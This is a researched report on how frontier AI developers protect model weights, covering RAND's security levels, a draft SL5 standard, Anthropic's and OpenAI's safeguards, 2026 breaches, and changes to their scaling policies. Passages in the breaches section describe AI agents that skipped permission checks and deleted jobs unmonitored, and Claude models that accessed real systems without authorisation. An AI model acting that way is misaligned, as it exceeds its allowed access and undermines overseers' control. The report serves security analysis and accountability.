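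Strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another. A company with a highly secure data centre can still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten copy on a less secure server. So a company's announcement that it has adopted one or two SL4 measures does not show that it has reached SL4.

### How to read a level

The experts estimated how likely each attack was to succeed against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. They counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if other obstacles remained. The "over 80%" for planting an employee is therefore the estimated chance that a top-priority operation gets someone useful hired at an ordinary company. The percentages are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. They are not estimates of the chance that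 a government will steal a frontier model, and nobody has measured the probability that a particular developer will lose its weights.

The levels describe protection against a single operation, but a state can run many. Suppose a company at SL4 stops 95% of standard state operations and faces 20 of them in a year. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The true figure would be lower, because a defence that stops one operation will often stop similar ones. Still, a company could meet the definition of SL4 and have a substantial chance of its weights being stolen within a few years.

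Nevo and colleagues call their benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Each level's list of security measures is an estimate of the minimum required. A company might get the same protection by other means, or adopt every measure on the list and remain insecure because it implemented them badly. A company or critic that names a level is giving an opinion, which is more credible if it comes from someone who has inspected the company's systems.

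The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain and on what amateurs and criminals can do, but they agreed much less about SL4 and SL5. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures would keep everybody out. At the other, some thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. An observer can therefore be more confident about what falling short of SL2 means than about how much a company gains by moving from SL3 to SL4.

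### Choosing a level for a model

The scale does not set which models need which level. Nevo and colleagues note a "lively debate" about how much protection different models need, if any. They suggest considering what the model can do, whether its abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can already get similar abilities elsewhere.

To turn these considerations into a level, one has to ask who would want the model and how hard they would try to get it. Consider three hypothetical models:

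- The first is no better than models that anyone can download. Stealing it adds almost no danger, so SL2 might be enough to protect the company's business.
- The second could coach an amateur through making a pathogen. Terrorist groups would want it, which suggests at least SL3. If a state seems likely to steal the model and then leak or lose it, the company needs a higher level.
- The third could do the work of AI researchers. A rival government might make stealing it a top priority, which suggests SL5.

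Two people can agree that a company is at SL3, and that SL3 will not stop a state from stealing its model, yet disagree about whether this is a problem. Their disagreement is about how dangerous the model is and who is likely to try to steal it, which RAND's scale doesn't measure.

The fairest way to infer leaders' beliefs from their security is to compare it with the dangers they themselves describe. If a leader says that a model could decide the balance of power between countries, then states have a strong reason to want it, and it needs SL4 or SL5. If a leader warns only about extremists, that warning supports SL3. A critic who holds the second leader to SL5 has to add a premise that the leader may not accept, such as that a state would steal the model and let it spread.

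### A draft standard for SL5

In March 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out part of the highest level in more detail. It is a first draft written for the SL5 Task Force, an industry non-profit founded a year earlier. About 100 people work on the task force's technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers and government specialists. OpenAI's head of security and Clinton of Anthropic are among the draft's named contributors, although they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

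The draft is more specific than RAND about which models need SL5. Its main case is a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. The group argues that, at that stage, a model's value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company and less from serving customers. This matters because the draft forbids connecting the SL5 network to outside networks, so customers could not reach a model on it over the internet.

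Within that network, the weights sit in further isolated "weight enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed. Engineers cannot write and run code there interactively. Research experiments that a model designs and runs take place outside the enclave, in confined parts of the wider network. Hardware also limits how much data can leave an enclave, so a thief who defeats every other defence still cannot extract all the weights in a reasonable time.

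Thiergart and colleagues do not give a figure for the cap, but a rough calculation shows why it could work. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits and ten years is about 316 million seconds, so a cap of about 51,000 bits per second would make copying the file take ten years. It would still let out about 6,300 characters of plain text every second, which is plenty for a few researchers but tight for a company running thousands of copies of a model at once. The group suggests, among other measures, removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. The cap would also make it hard to train one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data on encrypted physical media. The group lists this as an unsolved problem.

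The building requirements come from US government rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. The rooms have shielding against stray radio signals, no wireless devices and, unless safety codes require them, no windows. Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times. They go through interviews and fresh checks every 13 months, and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the job. The chips must be able to block the host computer from accessing their memory, even if an attacker controls that computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not yet do this independently of the host's processor, and chipmakers must design such features into a chip before manufacturing begins.

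The group acknowledges that private companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as a government can, so the state may have to help. The draft lets a company's own chief security officer approve its secure rooms, and the group asks whether that provides meaningful assurance. The group also acknowledges that the draft has no measures specifically for a model that tries to copy itself out, though it classifies this as a kind of insider threat.

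This first version concentrates on work that takes years, so observers can look for specific signs of preparation, such as plans for secure sites, negotiations with chipmakers and a programme for vetting staff, though outsiders may not be able to see them. The leaders' own forecasts leave little time for this work. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and Amodei's remark in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own. If these forecasts are right, the models that most need SL5 protection could arrive before it is ready.

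### A parallel scale for research ideas

A developer could guard its weights at SL5 and still lose the methods it used to make them. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a second scale for protecting these methods, called insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). It uses the same five classes of attacker and draws on the views of 20 experts. They identified 44 ways to steal research ideas. Most also apply to weights, but six are new, including coaxing information out of employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

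Ideas are harder to contain than model weights because a company cannot confine them to a few servers. A training method may exist in code on many laptops, in documents, in a slideshow for executives and in the memories of everyone who worked on it. The experts thought even amateurs could succeed with several of the attacks, such as using exposed passwords or learning secrets from former employees, because those attacks depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

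The main defence is to divide up knowledge so that no single person has all of it. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive research to colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with code names, lists of authorised people and separate confidentiality agreements. By ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and the company restricts employees' foreign travel and reviews what they publish. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work remotely on the protected ideas, and the company provides living quarters on site.

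These rules would disrupt researchers' daily work, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply here than they do in protecting weights. Their experts disagreed about whether the most expensive physical measures were worth the cost. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered shielded and soundproofed rooms essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were necessary or good value.

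A developer can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level four for its weights and level two for its ideas. That might suit a company that mainly fears terrorists, who could use a finished model but could not train one. It would offer much less protection against a rival state with its own chips and engineers, which could steal the ideas and use them to train a comparable model.

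## How well developers protect their weights now

OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, according to two people who described security reviews of both companies to the *Financial Times* (4 December 2026). If so, the companies can probably keep out criminal gangs but cannot count on keeping out a government. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) adds that the reviewers saw a potential for catastrophic misuse.

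The rating is hard to check because its sources are anonymous, and Faisal notes that Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report. Anthropic disputed the characterisation of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who has studied both companies' security, spoke on the record and was slightly harsher than the anonymous sources. She said that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3," a level she put well below what a company needs to defend against China.

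Anthropic's objection has some force, because whether a company is at SL3 or just short of it depends on details that outsiders rarely see, such as how many copies of the weights exist, who can approve access to them and whether anyone reads the alerts. Reviewers without access could therefore rate a company's security too high or too low. But the objection matters much less to whether Anthropic could stop a state, because Anthropic itself says that its protections are not designed to. The case that OpenAI could not stop a state depends more on Rosen and the anonymous sources.

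### What Anthropic protects, and against whom

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every few months, with an appendix on weight security. Anthropic grades safeguards on its own scale and applies a tier called ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level") to its more capable models. It defines this tier separately from RAND's SL3, despite the similar names.

In the February edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes ASL-3 as strong protection against most people who might try to steal weights. That covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies and insiders without access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic puts three kinds of attacker out of scope:

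- state programmes that specifically target the company, for example through new attack techniques or a recruited employee;
- about ten non-state groups with resources like a state's, which can build new attacks out of "zero-days" (flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about);
- sophisticated insiders, who have or can request access to the systems that process weights.

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders matters for the December rating. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders too, so a company could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of it. Rosen's "not even fully" is therefore what one would expect from Anthropic's own description of its defences, whatever the RAND reviewers could or couldn't see. (An attacker who is out of scope may still meet some resistance. Anthropic just doesn't claim that the resistance is enough.)

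The excluded group may also be larger than the word "sophisticated" suggests. Anthropic sells its main models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Read literally, its definition could include engineers at those companies who can access the machines that run Claude. Google also trains competing models.

A few copies are kept on more secure networks. Anthropic makes versions of Claude for national security work, which run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and everyone who uses them needs at least a Secret clearance. This shows that a developer can serve a frontier company's model from an isolated network if the customers are few and vetted. Isolating these copies does little to prevent theft, though, because in February the strongest of these versions was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sold commercially, and a thief would go after the commercial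 copies.

### How the controls work

Anthropic lists ten notable controls on its weights. The easiest way to understand them is to imagine an outside criminal trying to get past them.

Anthropic's staff log in with a physical security key that responds only to the genuine site, so a password stolen through a fake login page is not enough to get in. To guard against malicious software, staff machines run only programs that Anthropic has approved. A stolen login session for a privileged cloud account lasts an hour at most. Systems that contain weights accept only devices that Anthropic manages, and sensitive resources reject commands from networks it hasn't approved.

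Anthropic keeps its model weights in a separate part of its network, so a criminal who gets into a less important system still has to cross into that part to reach them. A second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights. Cloud rules block anyone from writing the weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, and limits on outgoing data slow down copying. Software also collects the logs in one place and checks them for unusual patterns.

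These rules are a serious defence against someone with stolen credentials, but a much weaker one against an engineer who already has an approved laptop on an approved network and whose colleagues are used to approving the engineer's requests. A state with a zero-day in the software that enforces one of the rules can bypass that rule. RAND adds extra layers and dedicated hardware at SL4 that are meant to address both problems.

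Some of the controls date from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced ASL-3 protection and wrote that its initial implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". It has since described the controls publicly in a fair amount of detail but has said very little about how well they work.

### The same defences for stronger models

Anthropic's next Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web. An account of its weight security appendix on ai.rud.is lists the same ten controls as in February. Sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks were still out of scope, and Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could meet the standard of stopping them. Anthropic also attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but redacted the caveats and didn't show which six controls they applied to. The redaction is reasonable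 because a public list of weak points would help thieves, but outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses are in the login keys or in the limits on outgoing data.

The models, however, changed a great deal. In February, Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. By August it had Mythos 5, the model it restricted because of its hacking ability, and an unreleased model it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had no plans to release Model 2 externally. Staff used both models heavily for coding, for producing data and for tasks the models carry out on their own.

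Model 2 is close to the kind of model that RAND's highest security level is meant for. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a test in which models try to find the cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 got 62.8% of them right, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. That is roughly the point at which the draft SL5 standard calls for protection against a state's top-priority operations. Model 2 had not reached that point but was a good part of the way there, while protected by defences that Anthropic built against criminals. thezvi thinks it would be "extremely bad" if somebody stole the model.

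Keeping Model 2 inside the company should at least make it easier to guard, because Anthropic doesn't need to put a copy on every cluster that serves customers, or on other companies' clouds. A leader who took theft seriously might hold back a model partly for this reason, but there are also commercial reasons to do so, such as preventing competitors from distilling it.

Anthropic's reason for leaving states out of scope has also changed. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded states that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic's reason was that it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those states' ability to do harm. If so, protection against them was not yet needed, which fully answers the critics. In February 2026, however, Anthropic wrote that defending against such attackers "requires security investments beyond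 what we've currently achieved". This leaves the critics' question open, because the shortfall might come from cost, the time the work takes or a lack of will.

A company that doesn't improve its security also becomes less secure over time. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects attackers to become more sophisticated than it can reliably stop, because models are getting more capable faster than defences are maturing. Its estimate that about ten non-state groups can build new attacks from zero-days depends on that skill being rare. If a criminal gang can get a model to find the zero-days, it is no longer among the attackers that ASL-3 covers, even though no control has changed.

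States now have more reason to break into AI companies. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to the systems that encrypt data. According to Mehta, US officials had revealed that both OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. A spy who found a write-up of such a discovery could use it without the weights.

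### Break-ins and leaks in 2026

Several breaches occurred in 2026, and they provide a different kind of evidence from ratings and policies. Most of them reveal less about weight security than the headlines suggest.

The best-known case is a break-in at OpenAI in September by researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how they used Anthropic's Claude to do it. On RAND's scale, this was a tiny operation, smaller than a criminal syndicate's. If three people can get in, OpenAI's outer defences probably wouldn't delay an intelligence service for long.

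The break-in is limited evidence about weight security, for two reasons. First, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that it was part of a bug-hunting programme, the usual way for companies to have outsiders find flaws before criminals do. A company that never ran one would have fewer embarrassing stories and probably worse security. Second, RAND's levels measure how well a company protects its weights, which ought to sit behind further barriers. A break-in elsewhere in the company is a step towards the weights, but doesn't by itself show which level the company has reached.

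Anthropic had a more ordinary lapse in March, when it left draft material about Mythos in cloud storage that anyone could open, as vibecodehq's *Anthropic's Reported 'Mythos' Leak Exposed an Unreleased Model* recounts from *Fortune*. The files described the model but did not contain it. Anthropic has rules that should stop anyone from putting weights in such a place, so the leak is better evidence of carelessness with documents than with weights. In the April incident, contractors obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems, but they did not reach any weights either.

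An accident with Anthropic's own AI agents received less attention but bears more directly on theft. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's AI use. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents, also unmonitored, that skipped the usual permission checks. One of these deleted a large number of other jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of such computers.

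The agents were, in effect, insiders with an employee's access. They were discovered because they broke something. Copying weights causes no such damage, so if an agent had quietly copied a file instead, Anthropic would have had to rely on its other controls to notice.

Slow detection was also a problem in Anthropic's tests of its models' hacking skills. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation. The models had internet access because an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

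The models attacked other people's computers in an environment that Anthropic did not run, so the attacks are weak evidence about the monitoring around Anthropic's weights. But they show why limits on outgoing data are not enough without monitoring. A limit that stretches the copying to eighteen days gives defenders plenty of time to stop it if somebody is watching. If nobody notices for three months, a thief could copy the file almost five times.

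### Staff and money

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic expected that meeting its ASL-3 security standard would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or "security-adjacent" tasks, or 50 to 100 people for every 1,000 employees. The 100 specialists in a standard state operation can concentrate on a single way into the company's systems, while the defenders also have to protect customers' data, office networks and other systems.

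The 5–10% figure is a forecast of the staff the standard would need, not a count of the people doing the work. "Security-adjacent" is also a loose category, and a company could include people who spend little of their time protecting weights. The forecast was for a standard that doesn't cover attacks by states, so it is at best a lower bound for one that does.

By early April 2026, Anthropic had also launched a set of "moonshot" research projects on stronger protection and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. The projects are meant to find ambitious and possibly unconventional ways to protect against "the world's best-resourced attackers", according to a passage that thezvi quotes. Anthropic plans to complete significant projects of this kind by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research. This is what one would expect of leaders who believe that the worst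 danger will come from later models, and it counts against the view that they don't care about theft by states. How much it counts depends on the size of the projects, since launching a research project costs little and a company that wanted only to look serious would launch a few.

Anthropic says it is investing heavily to close the gap, according to Faisal, but that doesn't show whether the spending goes beyond what commercial interest justifies. Even a full security budget would leave out much of what the company gives up, because its accounts don't record slower research as security spending. Mehta reports that Rosen also wants the government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialist help, which no developer can buy.

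### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can judge security much better if the company gives them access. In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them, according to ai.rud.is. None was as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about, according to thezvi, so even a skilled outsider with three weeks of access missed the worst flaws. The RAND reviewers Anthropic complained about had no access, so they may have overlooked the company's most serious weaknesses as well as some of its strengths.

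The public evidence also covers some developers better than others. The ratings that became public in December are for OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic has said that no frontier developer can stop the most capable attackers, which would include those three. But it competes with them, it has not inspected their systems, and its own shortfall looks more forgivable if every developer shares it. Many of the known lapses are Anthropic's, but it chose to publish several of them, so the number doesn't show that it is the most careless developer. Treating each admission as evidence against a company's sincerity would favor companies that admit nothing.

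A theft might also stay secret. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident". A legal duty to report such incidents would help the public only if the developer noticed the theft, and skilled state hackers work hard to avoid detection.

Audits could look for weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic was to plan for independent checks of its assumptions about attackers, spot checks on whether its controls worked, and regular attacks by expert testers. The findings were to go to management, so the public might learn nothing from even a thorough programme. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. According to thezvi, the trust did not use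 this power for the August report but should next time.

Developers have since promised the White House external audits, whose scope will determine how much they reveal about weight theft. To test defences against theft thoroughly, auditors would have to examine everywhere the weights are stored, including other companies' clouds, and let specialists try to steal them with the methods a state would use. They could publish the level of attacker each company can stop while keeping the details secret. A narrower audit might only check whether a company follows its own security policy. Anthropic could pass such an audit with its current defences, because its policy does not require it to stop a state.

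## What developers have promised on weight security

Most leading developers have published a safety framework. Each framework sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which the company says a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

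A framework is better evidence of what leaders believe than a general warning. A chief executive who warns of catastrophe can explain weak security by saying that the dangerous models will come later, or that the harm won't come through theft. Those explanations are much harder to give once the company has specified a danger, the protection it requires and when that protection must be in place. Outsiders can then hold the company to its own standard without having to agree with RAND or the critics about how much security a model needs.

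A promise about weight security is the best evidence of what a developer believes when it falls due. Until then it requires almost nothing of the developer, so a company that thought the danger imaginary might still promise expensive protection for a model it never expected to build. Developers also write their own frameworks and can change them, so it matters what they changed and how close their models were at the time to the threshold for stronger security.

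### Anthropic's promises up to May 2025

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that at ASL-3 it would harden its security against non-state attackers and provide some defence against states. Among other measures, staff would work with the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and a dedicated team would test for insider threats. Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay release if its models outgrew its safeguards. Williams and Freund note that the policy made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent.

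Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. The ASL-3 standard now named the attackers it should stop, including criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, but gave less detail about how to stop them. It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, so the promise of some defence against states now covered only their broad, untargeted attacks. Anthropic also widened the exception, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

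Outsiders can check a list of security measures fairly easily, but the measures may be the wrong ones. A list of attackers to defend against stays relevant for longer, though only someone who has tested the defences can tell whether they would stop those attackers. Anthropic published its planned measures separately and called them non-binding. They included fake model weights as bait for intruders and sweeps of its offices for surveillance devices. Anthropic's forecast that ASL-3 would need 5–10% of employees to work on security or related tasks also dates from this rewrite. The company had already put that share at about 8% in May 2024, so the forecast did not commit it to any increase.

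Anthropic still promised to protect some later models from theft by states. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would need at least the next standard, ASL-4, which "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". Anthropic also expected to need ASL-4 for a model that gave substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. It had not worked out what ASL-4 would contain, but it described the safeguards in the policy as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

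Under the policy, if Anthropic could not protect a model that needed ASL-3, it could use interim measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, and would pause training any equally capable model. If interim measures were not enough, it would delete the weights. Anthropic thought this would rarely be necessary, but a company that took the promise seriously had a strong reason to get its security ready on time.

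### The change to insiders

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025. Later that month, Anthropic applied the policy's ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, which it said might be able to help people make biological weapons.

The new version changed only one footnote. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. It now excluded every insider who had, or could request, access to the systems that process weights.

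Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It said the biological danger at this threshold came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak that worked every time was more likely to cause this than a theft. Only a few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic reasoned that those employees added little to the risk. For models that could do AI research, it said the main danger was that a model would sabotage the company's work from inside, which could happen without a theft.

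The argument about biology is reasonable, since most terrorists would find it easier to look for a jailbreak than to recruit one of Anthropic's engineers. But Stein-Perlman pointed out on AI Lab Watch that many attackers can hack an insider, so a company that is vulnerable to its insiders is also vulnerable to those attackers. The argument about AI research is weaker, because Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security, which is mainly meant to prevent theft, for a model that could do the work of a junior researcher.

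Anthropic's timing is harder to defend than its reasoning, because everything in the changelog would have been equally true in October 2024, when it chose the narrower exclusion. It widened the exclusion only when it was about to be held to the standard. Stein-Perlman presumed that Anthropic could not meet the old wording, and no other explanation fits the date as well. If he was right, Anthropic kept its promise partly by reducing it, though it also did a lot of work to meet the remaining requirements.

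### Whether Anthropic met the standard in its partners' data centres

The same footnote was at the centre of a dispute in November 2025. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was breaking its own standard in other companies' data centres. That standard, ASL-3, was supposed to stop corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude, so copies of the weights presumably sat in many of their ordinary data centres. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, a competent team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The team could make small changes to the access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. Protecting a computer's memory from someone with that much access is extremely difficult.

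Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year, and compared the scandal it would cause to the one over Volkswagen's emissions. He objected that Anthropic had promised to stop these attackers and probably couldn't, though he didn't consider its arrangement very reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that ASL-3 protections covered every cloud and that the company had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 change dealt with the concern.

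Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also replied that the threat was out of scope because of the May change. He understood "insiders" to include people at partner companies with authorised access, and cited the US cybersecurity agency's definition. He thought it natural to group these people with Anthropic's own staff, because both are hard to defend against and companies already have selfish reasons to limit their numbers. He doubted that the partner companies had teams dedicated to stealing from their own partners. At this level of capability, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain them.

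Habryka answered that almost everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who worked for Anthropic. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people and estimated that Karnofsky's reading covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky disagreed, saying that few people at partners had authorised access to the weights and that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber them. He said the exclusion did not cover partner employees who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

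Habryka has the better argument about the wording. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and elsewhere in the standard it promised to document how models would meet the criteria in a partner's environment. The footnote also defines sophisticated insiders by their access to the systems that process weights, a much broader criterion than authorised access to the weights themselves. Karnofsky has the better argument about the danger, because a theft by Google would be a business scandal but would not by itself give Claude to terrorists.

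So the dispute is poor evidence that Anthropic's leaders don't believe their warnings, but it shows how little outsiders can learn from a loosely worded promise. Outsiders could not tell whether the standard excluded dozens of people or thousands, and Anthropic could not answer that publicly without describing its partners' defences. Karnofsky, who went on to lead the next rewrite of the policy, said he would press for clearer wording in the next version and had become more doubtful about including so much detail at all.

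### Version 3.0 and its successors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and it moves protection against states from the first group to the second. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the newest version, has applied since 8 July and keeps this division.

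| What the model can do | Weight security Anthropic promised in May 2025 | Anthropic's own plan since July 2026 | What Anthropic recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Give expert teams major help with new weapons | ASL-4 expected | At least ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
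| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 for a dramatic speed-up | Research projects on stronger security and thorough monitoring of its own AI development | Roughly SL4 |

(The definitions of the capabilities changed between the two versions, so the rows match only approximately.)

Anthropic gave up a promise about future protection without lowering its existing protection. Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals didn't match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

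Even Anthropic's recommendation may be weaker than its old promise. Williams and Freund treat SL4 as the successor to ASL-4, while Stein-Perlman thought ASL-4 was closer to SL5. For a model that automates AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even groups backed by "top-tier states" could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. It says this would "likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4". But RAND designed SL4 to stop most of a leading state's standard operations, and a state might well make stealing such a model a top priority. Anthropic also says that the requirement depends on who the attackers are. For instance, developers would not need to defend their weights against each other if a credible safety regime bound them all.

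Anthropic said it made the change because it could not do this alone. It argued that if it paused to build strong protection while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund add another reason. A company that must adopt very expensive protection when its model crosses a threshold has an incentive to find that the model has not crossed it. The promise could make the company's risk assessments less honest.

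On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached the threshold of fully doing the work of a junior researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that threshold would not have required Anthropic to protect the model's weights against states, but crossing the next one would have.

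Anthropic has since revised the threshold for automated AI research several times. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic clarified in April that this meant progress in what AI can do, not in researchers' productivity. Since July, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. An AI contribution that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, leaving the overall pace unchanged, does not cross the threshold. Anthropic admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Axios quotes Anthropic as writing in its August Risk Report that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, which makes the problem worse.

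A few commitments still depend on that threshold. Anthropic says that if it is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match their protection, delaying if necessary. Both commitments require Anthropic to know a great deal about its competitors. In August 2026, an analyst told Axios that Anthropic was essentially in the lead and would probably reach AGI first if it didn't pause. But Anthropic said Model 2 had not crossed the threshold, so being ahead did not oblige it to delay.

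Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought the company probably would not have paused anyway, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

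*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the policy's rewrite, argues that a company remains accountable for a broken promise even when breaking it is right. It quotes Habryka, who called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic should never have published it. Anthropic did not break the letter of the old policy, because it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and removed the promise before any model triggered it. But people who had relied on the company to have state-level protection ready for its most powerful models lost that assurance.

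### OpenAI's framework and the Astra case

In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised security that would prevent the theft of any model whose risk was "high" or "critical" before safeguards. It also promised not to develop a model further if the risk was still critical after safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (April 2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. For example, a model reaches High in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice make a known biological threat, and Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI (2026) added a separate framework in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and Europe, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

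OpenAI requires a long list of security practices for a model rated High in any of the three areas. For instance, staff must have only the access their jobs require, several people should approve changes to critical infrastructure, and a team must be on call day and night. OpenAI doesn't say which attackers these practices should stop. Many of them are normal at a well-run technology company, and OpenAI could follow every one and still be unable to keep out a state. The promise is therefore easy to keep and hard to compare with Anthropic's or with RAND's levels. It took effect in July 2025, when OpenAI said ChatGPT Agent might have dangerous biological capabilities. OpenAI later rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyberattacks.

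OpenAI did not specify the protection required for Critical models, a gap that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out soon after the rewrite. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

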